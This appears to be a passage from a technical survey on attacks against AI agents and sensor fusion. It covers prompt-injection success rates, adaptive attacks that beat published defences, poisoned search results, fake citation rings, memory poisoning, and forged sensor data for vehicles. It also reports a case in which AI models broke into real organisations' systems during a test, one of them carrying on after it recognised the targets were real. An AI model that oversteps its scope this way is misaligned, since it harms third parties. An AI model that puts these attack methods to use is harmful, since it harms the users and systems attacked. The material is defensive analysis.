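With a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, 3.1% would grow to about 38% after fifteen attempts. The measured rate was 20%, which suggests that failures cluster in certain scenarios. An attacker who finds one of these scenarios will succeed much more often than average.

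Outsiders helped build this benchmark, but Anthropic ran it and its own models came first. OpenAI's tests give a different ranking. In an August update, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna is the most robust of the three in OpenAI's tests but by far the least robust in the Anthropic card. A published rate therefore depends heavily on which attacks the tester chose.

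Fixed attacks also favour newer models, because the attackers could not adapt to those models. Anthropic adds tests in which attackers refine their attempts. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning. The safeguards are detectors that inspect incoming content and, for browsing, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

| Task | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
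|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the same data, Opus 5 failed in about half a percent of individual attack attempts on coding tasks, and in a third of all coding scenarios after 200 attempts. The coding attackers had practised on earlier models, not on Opus 5, so a fully adapted attacker might do better.

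The Decoder reported the browsing result, zero failures in 129 scenarios, under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result holds only with the safeguards on. Even then, the true failure rate for scenarios of the same kind could be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence), and the result gives no assurance about new kinds of attack.

According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a February 2026 coding test that allowed 200 attempts. In the July coding test, attacks succeeded against its successor, Opus 4.8, in 23 of 40 scenarios. The newer model may have been weaker, but it is more likely that the July test was harder.

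### Whether the flaw can be removed

Many security researchers think that no amount of work on present language models will remove this flaw. They argue that tokens carry no privileges, that any filter that checks the text is itself a trained model an attacker can fool in the same way, and that attackers will devise new attacks when a defence stops the current ones. If all this is right, attackers will always be able to find some text that takes control of the agent.

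The best evidence for the argument is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), a paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It tested twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to make a model misbehave. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. Nasr and colleagues attacked the defences with an automated loop, in which a model proposes an attack, receives a score for it and revises it, and through a competition with over 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

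Two of the defences try to make up for the missing privileges through prompting. One marks off the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95%. The adaptive attacks often presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to finish before the user's request, so repeating the request didn't help. Another defence, MetaSecAlign, trains the model to ignore injected instructions, but its failure rate rose from 2% against fixed attacks to 96% against adaptive ones. Attacks on trained defences often worked by imitating a message from the developer.

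Nasr and colleagues got past three of four separate filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office rules, so a filter that blocked them would also block real rules. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they must have come from the content it read. Adaptive attacks beat MELON 76% of the time. This rose to 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked and wrote instructions that took effect only in the first run.

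These results discredit the earlier tests, but they don't establish that the flaw is permanent. The paper argues for better evaluation. A defence other than the twelve that were broken might still work, and the attackers had generous conditions. Against the filters, the attack program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a real product needn't reveal.

The missing privileges mean that nobody can guarantee a model will separate instructions from data, but they don't show that models can't learn to do so. Human assistants also read text with no built-in mark separating the two, and most of them would not empty a bank account because a letter told them to. Training seems to have helped. In the browsing test without safeguards, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 81 of 129 scenarios and against Opus 5 in 11. Greater general ability doesn't explain this improvement,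 because the highly capable Mythos 5 failed in 71 scenarios and the smaller Sonnet 5 in only 9.

Filters can also help even if some attacks get past them. The detectors cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 in coding from 0.56% to 0.18% of attempts. With Mythos 5, the rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and attackers broke three more scenarios than before. Anthropic argues that an attack has to beat both its detectors and its action classifier, and that the two fail independently. If so, the chance of beating both is the product of their failure rates. But Nasr and colleagues got past several guardrails at once, and text written to look like a normal part of the job could deceive both layers for the same reason.

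It is uncertain how much attackers adapt outside the laboratory. Google found mostly crude attempts in its crawl, and Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection with each attempt. But anyone can subscribe to a popular agent, practise attacks on it in private, and publish only the one that works, which can then reach every agent that reads the page.

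OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, The Decoder reports. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise rejects the idea that one can solve it and move on. The practical question is then whether attacks succeed rarely enough for the risk to be acceptable.

Suppose a company's agents read a million emails a day and one in 10,000 contains a competent injection. If 3.1% of those injections work, attackers succeed about three times a day. At 0.2%, they succeed about once every five days. That large improvement would probably be good enough if each success meant a three-dollar payment. If a success means that the agent deletes the customer database, it is still far too often, and the company needs to limit what the agent can do regardless of what it has read.

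## False information from websites, tools and memory

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a televised consumer-protection investigation from March 2026 in which investigators invented a fitness tracker called the "Apollo-9" and published many fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices for a smart health bracelet. Even a model that ignored every instruction on a web page could still recommend the Apollo-9, because the user's task involves reading reviews and the model could believe the fake ones.

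### Why relying on sources makes deception easier

Developers give language models search tools partly to stop them from inventing answers. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a "grounding paradox" in which an agent that defers to outside sources invents less but is easier to deceive when those sources contain false information.

Suppose an agent follows its sources on a share $w$ of questions and its own knowledge on the rest. Its sources are wrong with probability $e_s$ and its own knowledge with probability $e_k$:

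$$P(\text{wrong}) = w\,e_s + (1-w)\,e_k$$

If the sources are wrong 3% of the time and the agent's own knowledge 20% of the time, raising $w$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the error rate from 11.5% to 4.7%. But if an attacker controls the sources' content on one question, $e_s$ is 1 for that question, and the same change raises the probability of a wrong answer from 60% to 92%. A developer who measures only average accuracy will miss this weakness because the average improves.

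The agent could avoid this by deferring only to trustworthy sources. Zhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models can detect inconsistencies in tool outputs when asked to. The researchers suspect that training discourages models from disputing information they are given, much as it encourages them to agree with users.

### Poisoned search results

To measure the problem, Zhan and colleagues built POTEMKIN, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' output. They ran it more than 11,000 times on five agents built on models from 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 models wrote the false material.

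In one group of experiments, the agent had to judge whether a claim was true or false after a search that returned ten passages. The 150 claims came from an existing fact-checking dataset. One, three or five of the ten passages were false. The researchers measured the *drift rate*, the share of the agent's verdicts that were wrong:

$$DR = P(r \neq y \mid r \neq \bot)$$

Here $r$ is the agent's verdict, $y$ is the truth, and $\bot$ means the agent declined to give a verdict. An agent that declines 90 of 100 questions and gets five of the other ten wrong has a drift rate of 50%, although it misinforms its user only five times. The rate also includes errors the agent would have made without poisoning, so the column without poisoning is the baseline.

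| Agent | No false passages | 1 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 5 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 37.3% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 29.3% | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.4% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 66.2% |
| Overall | 7.9% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

Most of the effect came from a single false passage. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control most of what the agent reads, and a defence that acts only once false passages outnumber true ones will act too late. Claude's rate was lower at five passages than at three, which might mean that heavy poisoning is easier to notice, but with about 150 claims per condition the difference could also be chance.

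In tests by Zhan and colleagues, plain wording in the style of a news agency misled the agents most, with a drift rate of 54.8%, against 42.4% for formal academic prose full of citations and 36.9% for rumours. The researchers had expected the academic style to be the most persuasive. In one run, GPT-4o read a dry passage stating that a New Zealand law "does not prohibit particular procedures", then rated a false claim about what the law allows as true with high confidence. The researchers think that training has made models resist text that tries too hard to persuade, but not text that simply states things as fact.

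They also report that agents rejected true claims more often when the wording was hedged ("results suggest") than when it was confident, at rates of 14.5% and 6.8%. That is only about ten rejected claims against five, and the whole increase comes from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o and Claude showed no difference. This is too little evidence for a general claim about how agents treat scientific language.

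### Fake papers that cite each other

The other group of experiments used a frozen copy of a real citation database with 9,878 papers. The researchers added fake papers that cited one another in a circle, so an agent that followed one fake paper's references reached more fakes. They then asked the agents for literature reviews. Qwen2.5 opened at least one fake paper in 96.1% of runs, GPT-4o in 94.6%, DeepSeek-V3 in 74.7%, Claude in 25.3% and Llama 3 in 5.6%. Once an agent had opened a fake paper, more than half of the papers it looked up afterward were fake, on average. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 both presented an invented survey as a key paper in their reviews.

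The paper's abstract describes agents collapsing into infinite loops, but the agents revisited the fake papers two or more times in only 0.9% of runs. Opening a fake paper isn't in itself a failure either, since a careful reader may have to open it to tell that it's fake. The wasted lookups and the invented references in finished reviews are better evidence of harm.

Llama 3 both opened a paper and followed references in only 8 of 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those 8. It seems by far the safest of the five because in most of the other runs it never got far enough to encounter the fakes. A low drift rate can also mislead, because an agent that never searches never sees the false passages and answers from its own knowledge. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend treating such an agent as untested.

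They report a second rate that covers only runs with real use of the tools, and by this measure Claude's figure doubles to 50.9%. This rate has its own bias, because their definition of real use includes following references, which the trap also encourages. The selected runs may therefore include too many in which the trap worked.

Leaving out Llama 3 also weakens the paper's main conclusion, that agents that resist one attack are often vulnerable to the other. Of the four remaining agents, Claude did best against both attacks and Qwen2.5 did worst against both. A repeat with newer models confirms the more modest claim that resisting false passages doesn't guarantee resisting fake citations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest drift rate of five newer agents, at 26.3% with half the passages false, but it entered the citation trap in 58% of runs.

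The newer agents, which also included GPT-5.2, had an average drift rate of 42.5% at that level of poisoning, compared with 58.4% for the earlier agents. They entered the citation trap in 72.7% of runs on average. The paper calls this essentially unchanged, which is true only if the earlier average excludes Llama 3. But the newer agents used about 36% of their lookups on the fakes, down from 54%.

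When the researchers prompted agents to scrutinise what their tools returned, the success rate of false passages fell from 41% to 14%. However, the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when there was no attack also fell, from 83% to 54%.

### What happens when agents check

Bi and colleagues tested ten more recent agents on 120 shopping questions. The agents could search and open 72,039 real web pages, plus 770 pages the researchers had added to promote invented brands. Each false claim came in three forms: as a bare assertion, such as a personal post; within a buying guide or review; and backed by invented ratings, certificates and test reports.

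The table shows how often agents that had come across an invented brand recommended it. Even calling a brand "worth considering" counted as a recommendation. The second figure in each cell is for agents whose prompt warned them about poisoned content.

| Agent | Bare assertion | Inside a guide or review | With invented evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% → 17.2% | 38.6% → 19.6% | 51.6% → 33.3% |
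| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% → 33.3% | 47.6% → 49.2% | 46.8% → 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% → 10.9% | 32.3% → 24.2% | 35.9% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 59.7% → 35.5% | 59.3% → 42.6% | 69.4% → 60.3% |

Each percentage seems to be based on about 60 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. But the warning clearly helped Claude and Kimi, and it barely helped GPT-5.6 Sol. It also made all ten agents' answers slightly less useful, although the loss was far smaller than in the POTEMKIN test.

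With the warning, agents sought and found independent evidence about the brand in 17% of cases, up from about 2%. That share was the same for all three forms of the claim, yet warned agents recommended the brand more often after invented evidence (38.6% of cases) than after bare assertions (28.6%). Warned agents visibly accepted the brand and then found independent evidence in only 23 cases, and they dropped the brand in 17 of those. Bi and colleagues conclude that checking rarely leads to correction, but their counts suggest that checking usually worked in this small sample and that agents hardly ever checked after accepting a claim.

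An invented product is also hard to check. Zscaler's models all rejected the fake DeBank site when the official one was among their pages, but the Apollo-9 has no manufacturer whose page could contradict the reviews. The best clue is that no independent source mentions the product, which an agent can discover only by searching.

Checking whether a page is true isn't always enough either. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding pages that were entirely factual but answered a slightly different question. For example, a search for who won a prize in 2019 might return a correct page about 2018. Across 12 combinations of model and test, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3. So the agent also has to check that the evidence concerns the question it was asked.

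False evidence can do harm even when the agent reaches the right answer. *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago et al., 2026) planted fake results and decoy pages in security puzzles where an agent has to find hidden text. Agents that still solved the puzzle typically needed 20 more turns. Some of the planted material was instructions, so the extra turns are not due to false evidence alone. As an example outside puzzles, the paper describes an attacker who adds a forged log entry marking a problem as "remediated". An agent investigating the break-in might then stop looking, even though the entry contains no instruction to stop.

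### False content that stays

Many agents draw on a store of documents, from which software retrieves the passages most similar to each question. A false document in that store can mislead the agent whenever a similar question comes up, until somebody removes it. When the agent or a separate program condenses what the agent has read into short notes for its memory, the process can also remove the evidence of where a statement came from.

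Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the process with two operations. After session $t$, the system updates its memory $M$ with the record of that session, $\tau_t$. Before the next session, it retrieves the notes $c_{t+1}$ that seem relevant to the user's new request $x_{t+1}$:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t) \qquad\qquad c_{t+1} = \rho(M_t, x_{t+1})$$

Suppose an email claims that the user wants a copy of all invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a preference might leak every later invoice, even when it can no longer see the email. The stored note can also propagate. When the agent retrieves the note and acts on it, the record of that action becomes a new note with the same content, so deleting the first note no longer removes the false claim. Agents can also store their own errors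 without any attacker. Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems and found all of them susceptible, though to very different degrees.

*MemPoison* (2026) found that memory systems that stored text in intact pieces were the most vulnerable to false content. Summarising the text or splitting it into separate facts diluted the false content. False content also did more damage when it came from a tool or another agent than when it came from the user.

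*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured an attack of this kind in stages. The attacker controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read. The document contains text designed to make the assistant store a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. That text is an instruction, so the attack begins as a prompt injection. But the stored memory is a plain statement about the user, so a later session contains no injected instruction to detect.

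For any one later conversation, the attack works only if all three stages do:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

With GPT-5.5 and memories meant to change how the assistant talks and advises, the measured rates were 99.8%, 92% and 54% when the later conversation was on a related topic, which multiply to about 50%. If later conversations were independent, the memory would have about a 97% chance of influencing at least one of five. On unrelated topics, the system rarely retrieved the memory, and GPT-5.5 never used it. Across the six models tested, the complete attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations. For memories meant to change what an agent does with its tools, the range was 3% to 66%.

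The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks by hand on commercial products. They planted the memory in 24 of 25 cases with both ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This confirms that the attack works outside the laboratory, but the figure isn't a success rate for attacks in general, because the researchers tested only attacks that had already worked.

One defence they tested is a set of standing instructions not to form memories at the request of outside content. A program refines these instructions against attacks. The table shows how often the false memory was stored, for the same kind of memory as in the GPT-5.5 example.

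| Model | No defence | With defence | With defence, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% |

All six models could still store memories when the user directly asked them to, so the protection didn't come from disabling the memory. For Kimi, though, the protection mostly disappeared once the attacker knew the defence. The defence also acts only when the assistant writes a memory, so it does nothing about false memories already stored.

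A-MemGuard, another defence, checks memories at retrieval for any that conflict with a consensus among related ones. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that this doesn't suit factual memories, which contain no reasoning to compare. A supplier's bank account number, for instance, may appear in a single note, with no other note to check it against. Storing the source with each note would help, because "An email from an unknown sender gave this account number" is much harder to mistake for established fact than the number alone.

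### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

An agent's belief about what kind of environment it is in also affects how it interprets everything else. Developers often test agents in simulated environments, where breaking into a computer harms nobody. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during such tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that reached real systems and mistook them for part of a test exercise. The task in each case was to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional target. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided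 the test environment. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which were affected.

The prompt was authentic and came from a party entitled to instruct the model, but it was inaccurate. The models had little reason to doubt it at first. Suppose a model gives odds of 999 to 1 that its environment is simulated, because its developer said so. Test environments commonly include realistic details, so a convincing company website is about equally likely in a simulated environment and a real one, and seeing it leaves the odds unchanged. Even a sign ten times as likely in a real environment lowers the odds only to about 100 to 1. Three such independent signs would bring them to about even.

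Such signs did appear, and the three models reacted differently. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. An internal research model noticed that the system it had entered belonged to an account unrelated to the task, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

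Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then wrongly persuaded itself that the environment was staged, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Developers always deploy models after training them, so a model in real use will encounter dates later than its training data, even though they may look strange to it. Mythos 5 never reconsidered, and interpreted later reactions from real systems as scripted.

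Anthropic argues that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims. That seems fair for the early part of each run, but less so for Opus 4.7, which carried on after its belief had become correct. The newest of the three models behaved best. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Most of this account comes from Anthropic itself. Irregular said its investigation was still under way, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed an attack by its models on the company Hugging Face, but those models broke out of an isolated test environment, whereas Anthropic's used a connection that was already open.

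In these cases, a test had real-world effects. The reverse can also happen, when an agent suspects that a customer's real work is a test. It might then fill a report with made-up figures or delete files it thinks are props. This could happen without a false prompt if the agent reasoned as Mythos 5 did when it treated genuine signs as evidence of staging. The incidents show that a model can reason this way, but not how often one would in ordinary work. Realistic tests may make the problem worse, since a model that has seen many convincing simulations has good reason to discount convincing details.

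Mistaking a simulation for reality usually does less harm than the reverse. An agent that refuses to attack a fictional company spoils a test, but the developer can run it again.

Anthropic thinks the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly specified which systems were in scope. An agent with a list of those systems can stay in scope without working out whether its surroundings are real. However, the list would have to identify machines and not just names, because in one of the incidents the fictional company had the same name as a real website.

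## Combining several sources into one estimate

A car with a camera, a LiDAR and a radar measures the road ahead in three ways and merges the results into one estimate, a process called *sensor fusion*. Fusion makes the estimate more accurate, and a forged reading is easier to notice because the car can compare it with readings from the other sensors. Both benefits depend on the sensors failing independently, so an attacker has good reason to make several fail at once.

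### What a second detection is worth

The obstacle detector from the first section fires on 95% of scenes with an obstacle and on 2% of empty ones, and one scene in a hundred contains an obstacle. One alarm justified a belief of 32%. Now suppose that a second detector with the same error rates also fires. If the two detectors err independently, their probabilities multiply:

$$\frac{0.95^2 \times 0.01}{0.95^2 \times 0.01 + 0.02^2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.96$$

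The belief rises this much because two independent detectors both fire on only 0.04% of empty scenes. If the second detector were a copy of the first, running on the same image, it would always give the same result and the belief would stay at 32%. Most real pairs fall between these two cases because fog or glare can affect both detectors.

Suppose there is also a 5% chance that an attacker forces both detectors to fire, whether or not an obstacle is there. On an empty scene, both now fire with probability $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.0004 \approx 0.0504$, and on a scene with an obstacle with probability $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.9025 \approx 0.907$. The belief becomes

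$$\frac{0.907 \times 0.01}{0.907 \times 0.01 + 0.0504 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15$$

Two alarms are now weaker evidence than one alarm was without the attacker. Whether a 15% probability is enough to brake depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Adding a third detector that the attacker can also trigger doesn't help. However many such detectors agree, the probability can't exceed 17%, because at least 5% of empty scenes produce the same unanimous alarm.

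If the attacker can trigger only one particular detector, again with a 5% chance, two alarms still justify a belief of 87%. The attack produces two false alarms only if the other detector errs by itself, which it does on 2% of empty scenes, so this happens in one empty scene out of a thousand (5% of 2%). An attacker who can trigger both detectors in one scene out of a thousand therefore weakens the evidence about as much as one who can trigger a single detector in one scene out of twenty.

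The same arithmetic applies to text. The fake reviews of the Apollo-9 fitness tracker appeared on many pages but came from one group of investigators. An agent that counted each page as a separate source would have greatly overestimated the strength of the evidence.

### Predicting, correcting and rejecting

Many vehicles use a *Kalman filter* to estimate quantities such as the distance to a parked lorry. The filter stores an estimate and its uncertainty, and it repeats the two steps of the loop from the first section, predicting the current state and then correcting the prediction with a new reading.

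Suppose the last estimate was 31 metres and the car has since moved one metre closer, so the filter predicts 30 metres. The prediction has a variance $P$ of 1, which means a typical error of one metre. A sensor with a variance $R$ of 4, or a typical error of two metres, now reads 32 metres. The filter calculates

$$r = y - \hat{x}^- \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R} \qquad \hat{x} = \hat{x}^- + K r$$

Here $\hat{x}^-$ is the prediction, $y$ the reading and $\hat{x}$ the new estimate. The *residual* $r$ is the gap between reading and prediction, and the *gain* $K$ is the fraction of that gap that the filter adds to the prediction. With these numbers $K$ is 0.2, so the estimate moves to 30.4 metres. Its variance falls to 0.8, then grows again before the next reading because the filter's prediction of the car's movement is never exact. A more precise sensor has a smaller $R$, so its readings have more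 influence on the estimate.

The residual also provides a test for bad readings. Ordinary errors give it a variance of $P + R = 5$, or a typical size of 2.2 metres. A common rule rejects any reading whose residual is more than three times that size, or 6.7 metres. Ordinary errors exceed this limit about three times in a thousand. The rule would reject a forged reading of 45 metres.

An attacker can get past this rule with smaller steps. If every forged reading is 6 metres above the current prediction, each one passes and pushes the estimate up by 1.2 metres (assuming the variance has grown back to 1 each time). After ten readings, the estimate is 12 metres too high. A single forged reading does little harm, since each later genuine reading removes a fifth of the remaining error. A better test would also check runs of readings, because genuine residuals scatter around zero and the forged ones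 are all positive. The attacker would then need even smaller steps and more time.

In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe the same pattern in published attacks. These filters correct brief errors, so attacks on satellite positioning often begin with a small error and let it grow. The main difficulty is keeping the forgery going. Attackers can also exploit the gain. When a car's other position sources become uncertain, $P$ rises and the filter gives more weight to the satellite position. In one attack in the survey, the attacker waits for such moments and can then shift the estimate far enough to take the car off the road.

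A large residual also doesn't show whether the measurement or the prediction is wrong. In Kim and colleagues' drone tests, sound had already corrupted the motion sensors' readings, so the software rejected correct readings from the satellite receiver.

### False data that leaves no residual

The residual test detects a forged reading only if it is inconsistent with the other readings. In 2009, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that an attacker who controls meters on an electricity grid can change the operator's estimate without changing the residuals.

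Let $x$ be the list of quantities to estimate, $z$ the list of readings and $e$ their ordinary errors. The matrix $H$ states how each reading depends on the quantities:

$$z = Hx + e \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = (H^T H)^{-1} H^T z \qquad\qquad r = z - H\hat{x}$$

The middle formula is the least-squares estimate, which makes the squared residuals as small as possible in total. The attacker chooses any error $c$ and adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. The estimate becomes $\hat{x} + c$, and the new residual is

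$$z + Hc - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x} = r$$

The attacker picks a false state of the world and changes every reading by exactly as much as that state would have.

When three equally good sensors measure the same distance, $H$ is a column of three ones and the least-squares estimate is the average of the readings. An attack of the form $Hc$ then adds the same number to all three readings.

| Attack | Readings (metres) | Estimate | Residuals |
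|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8, 30.1, 30.1 | 30.0 | −0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |
| 15 m added to one sensor | 44.8, 30.1, 30.1 | 35.0 | 9.8, −4.9, −4.9 |
| 15 m added to two sensors | 29.8, 45.1, 45.1 | 40.0 | −10.2, 5.1, 5.1 |
| 15 m added to all three | 44.8, 45.1, 45.1 | 45.0 | −0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |

If an attacker forges the readings of one of the three sensors, that sensor has the largest residual. If the attacker forges two, the remaining sensor has the largest residual, and a system that discards the outlier would estimate 45.1 metres. If the attacker forges all three, the residuals are the same as without an attack.

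An attacker often needs to control only some of the sensors. In a system with many quantities, each reading depends on only a few of them, so the attacker can often choose $c$ so that most entries of $Hc$ are zero. The attacker then needs to control only the sensors with non-zero entries, but has to know the relevant part of $H$.

A filter that predicts the next state might seem to offer more protection, because a false distance also has to change plausibly over time. Pajic, in *Securing Autonomy for Contested World*, sets out an attack that does this. The attacker makes the sensors report the state $x_t - d_t$ instead of the true state $x_t$, and lets the offset $d_t$ evolve according to the system's own physics:

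$$y_t = C(x_t - d_t) + v_t \qquad\qquad d_{t+1} = f(\hat{x}_t) - f(\hat{x}_t - d_t)$$

Here $C$ corresponds to $H$, $v_t$ is ordinary sensor noise, $f$ takes one state to the next, and $\hat{x}_t$ is the attacker's estimate of the true state. The readings closely match those of a system that really is in the false state and moves accordingly. The attack suits systems that are unstable without constant control, as many drones are. A tiny offset grows on its own, and the controller doesn't correct it because the readings look normal.

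Pajic calls an attack *ε-stealthy* if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attacked and the normal readings is at most $\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon^2}$. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. By a standard inequality, no detector's detection rate for such an attack can exceed its false alarm rate by more than $\varepsilon$. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, a detector that raises a false alarm in 1% of normal runs would detect at most 2% of attacks. According to Pajic, if a system is unstable without control and stable with it, the attacker can make $\varepsilon$ as small and the damage as large as desired. But if the system steers by camera, the attacker also has to supply images that match the false state, which is far harder than adding a number to a meter reading.

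### How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate

Suppose several sensors measure the same quantity, and an attacker may control up to $s$ of them, but nobody knows which. With $2s$ sensors, half could read 30 metres and half 45, with no way to tell which half is forged. With $2s+1$ sensors, the honest ones are in the majority, so the median always lies within the range of the honest readings. In the table, the median with one forged sensor is 30.1 metres, whereas the average is 35. Detecting an attack takes only $s+1$ sensors, because at least one is honest and its reading will differ from the forged ones.

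Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extend this to systems that change over time, with $x_{t+1} = Ax_t$ and readings $y_t = Cx_t + e_t$. The entries of $e_t$ are zero for honest sensors and can be anything at all for corrupted ones. The system can recover its state despite any $s$ corrupted sensors, after $T$ steps, exactly when

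$$\big|\,\text{supp}(Cz) \cup \text{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \text{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\,\big| > 2s \quad \text{for every } z \neq 0$$

Here $z$ is the difference between two possible initial states, and the expression on the left counts the sensors whose readings would differ between them at some point. Any two distinct initial states must therefore produce different readings on more than $2s$ sensors. Equivalently, the system must stay *observable* after any $2s$ sensors are removed, meaning that the remaining readings over those $T$ steps still determine the state.

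To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that only $2s$ sensors distinguish state A from state B, and divide them into two equal groups. If the true state is A, an attacker can make the sensors in one group read as they would in B. If the true state is B, an attacker can make the sensors in the other group read as they would in A. All the readings are the same in both cases, so no calculation can determine the true state from them.

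The number of corrupted sensors that can be tolerated is always less than half the total. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all choices of $A$ and $C$ reach the highest number below that limit, which is two for five sensors. But real systems can be exceptions, because engineers don't choose these matrices at random. For example, a vehicle might have two sensors for its position and three for its speed. A constant error in position doesn't affect the speed readings, so only the two position sensors can reveal it. The vehicle therefore can't correct even one corrupted sensor, and adding more speed sensors wouldn't help.

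Finding the state can be hard even when the condition holds. The best method looks for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain all the readings, but this search quickly becomes impractical as sensors are added. Fawzi and colleagues replace it with a fast calculation that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors that have them. For a single quantity at a single moment, this gives the median of the readings. In general, the fast method can tolerate fewer corrupted sensors than the exhaustive search.

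The theorem assumes that the system is linear, the set of corrupted sensors is fixed, and the uncorrupted sensors have no noise. Real sensors are noisy, so an attacker can always hide a small error in the noise. Designers also have to guess $s$, and a weakness shared by all sensors of one type can make $s$ much larger than they expected.

### Attacks on camera-LiDAR fusion

Fusion software for cars can combine sensor data at different stages. *Early fusion* combines image and LiDAR data before looking for objects. *Late fusion* looks for objects in each sensor's data separately and then matches the results.

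*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tests three detectors that use only LiDAR and five that combine it with a camera. The first attack is a simple one that forges laser points to suggest a car, regardless of what the camera records. It succeeded less than 1% of the time against some of the fusion algorithms, which is good evidence that fusion stops attacks that ignore one of the sensors.

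The *frustum attack* exploits a weakness of the camera without tampering with it. A single image shows an object's direction but not its distance. If software draws a box around a car in the image, the car could be anywhere inside a *frustum*, a widening pyramid that extends from the camera through the box. The attacker places forged LiDAR points inside a real car's frustum, nearer or farther than the car itself. The camera image shows a car in that direction, so the two sensors appear to agree.

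The attack closely resembles $a = Hc$. Of the car's two sensors, only the LiDAR properly measures distance along the camera's line of sight. If $c$ is a change in that distance, the camera's entry in $Hc$ is nearly zero, so the attacker only needs to forge the LiDAR data.

All eight detectors were significantly vulnerable across more than 75 million simulated attacks. The attacker needs to know the real car's approximate position but nothing about the software. A random cloud of up to 200 points worked about as well as points arranged in the outline of a car, which makes the attack easier with an imprecise laser. Some fusion algorithms allow only one LiDAR object per camera object. When these algorithms accept the fake object, they lose the real car, so the car seems to have moved. Hallyburton and colleagues also report that the attack evades existing defences against LiDAR spoofing.
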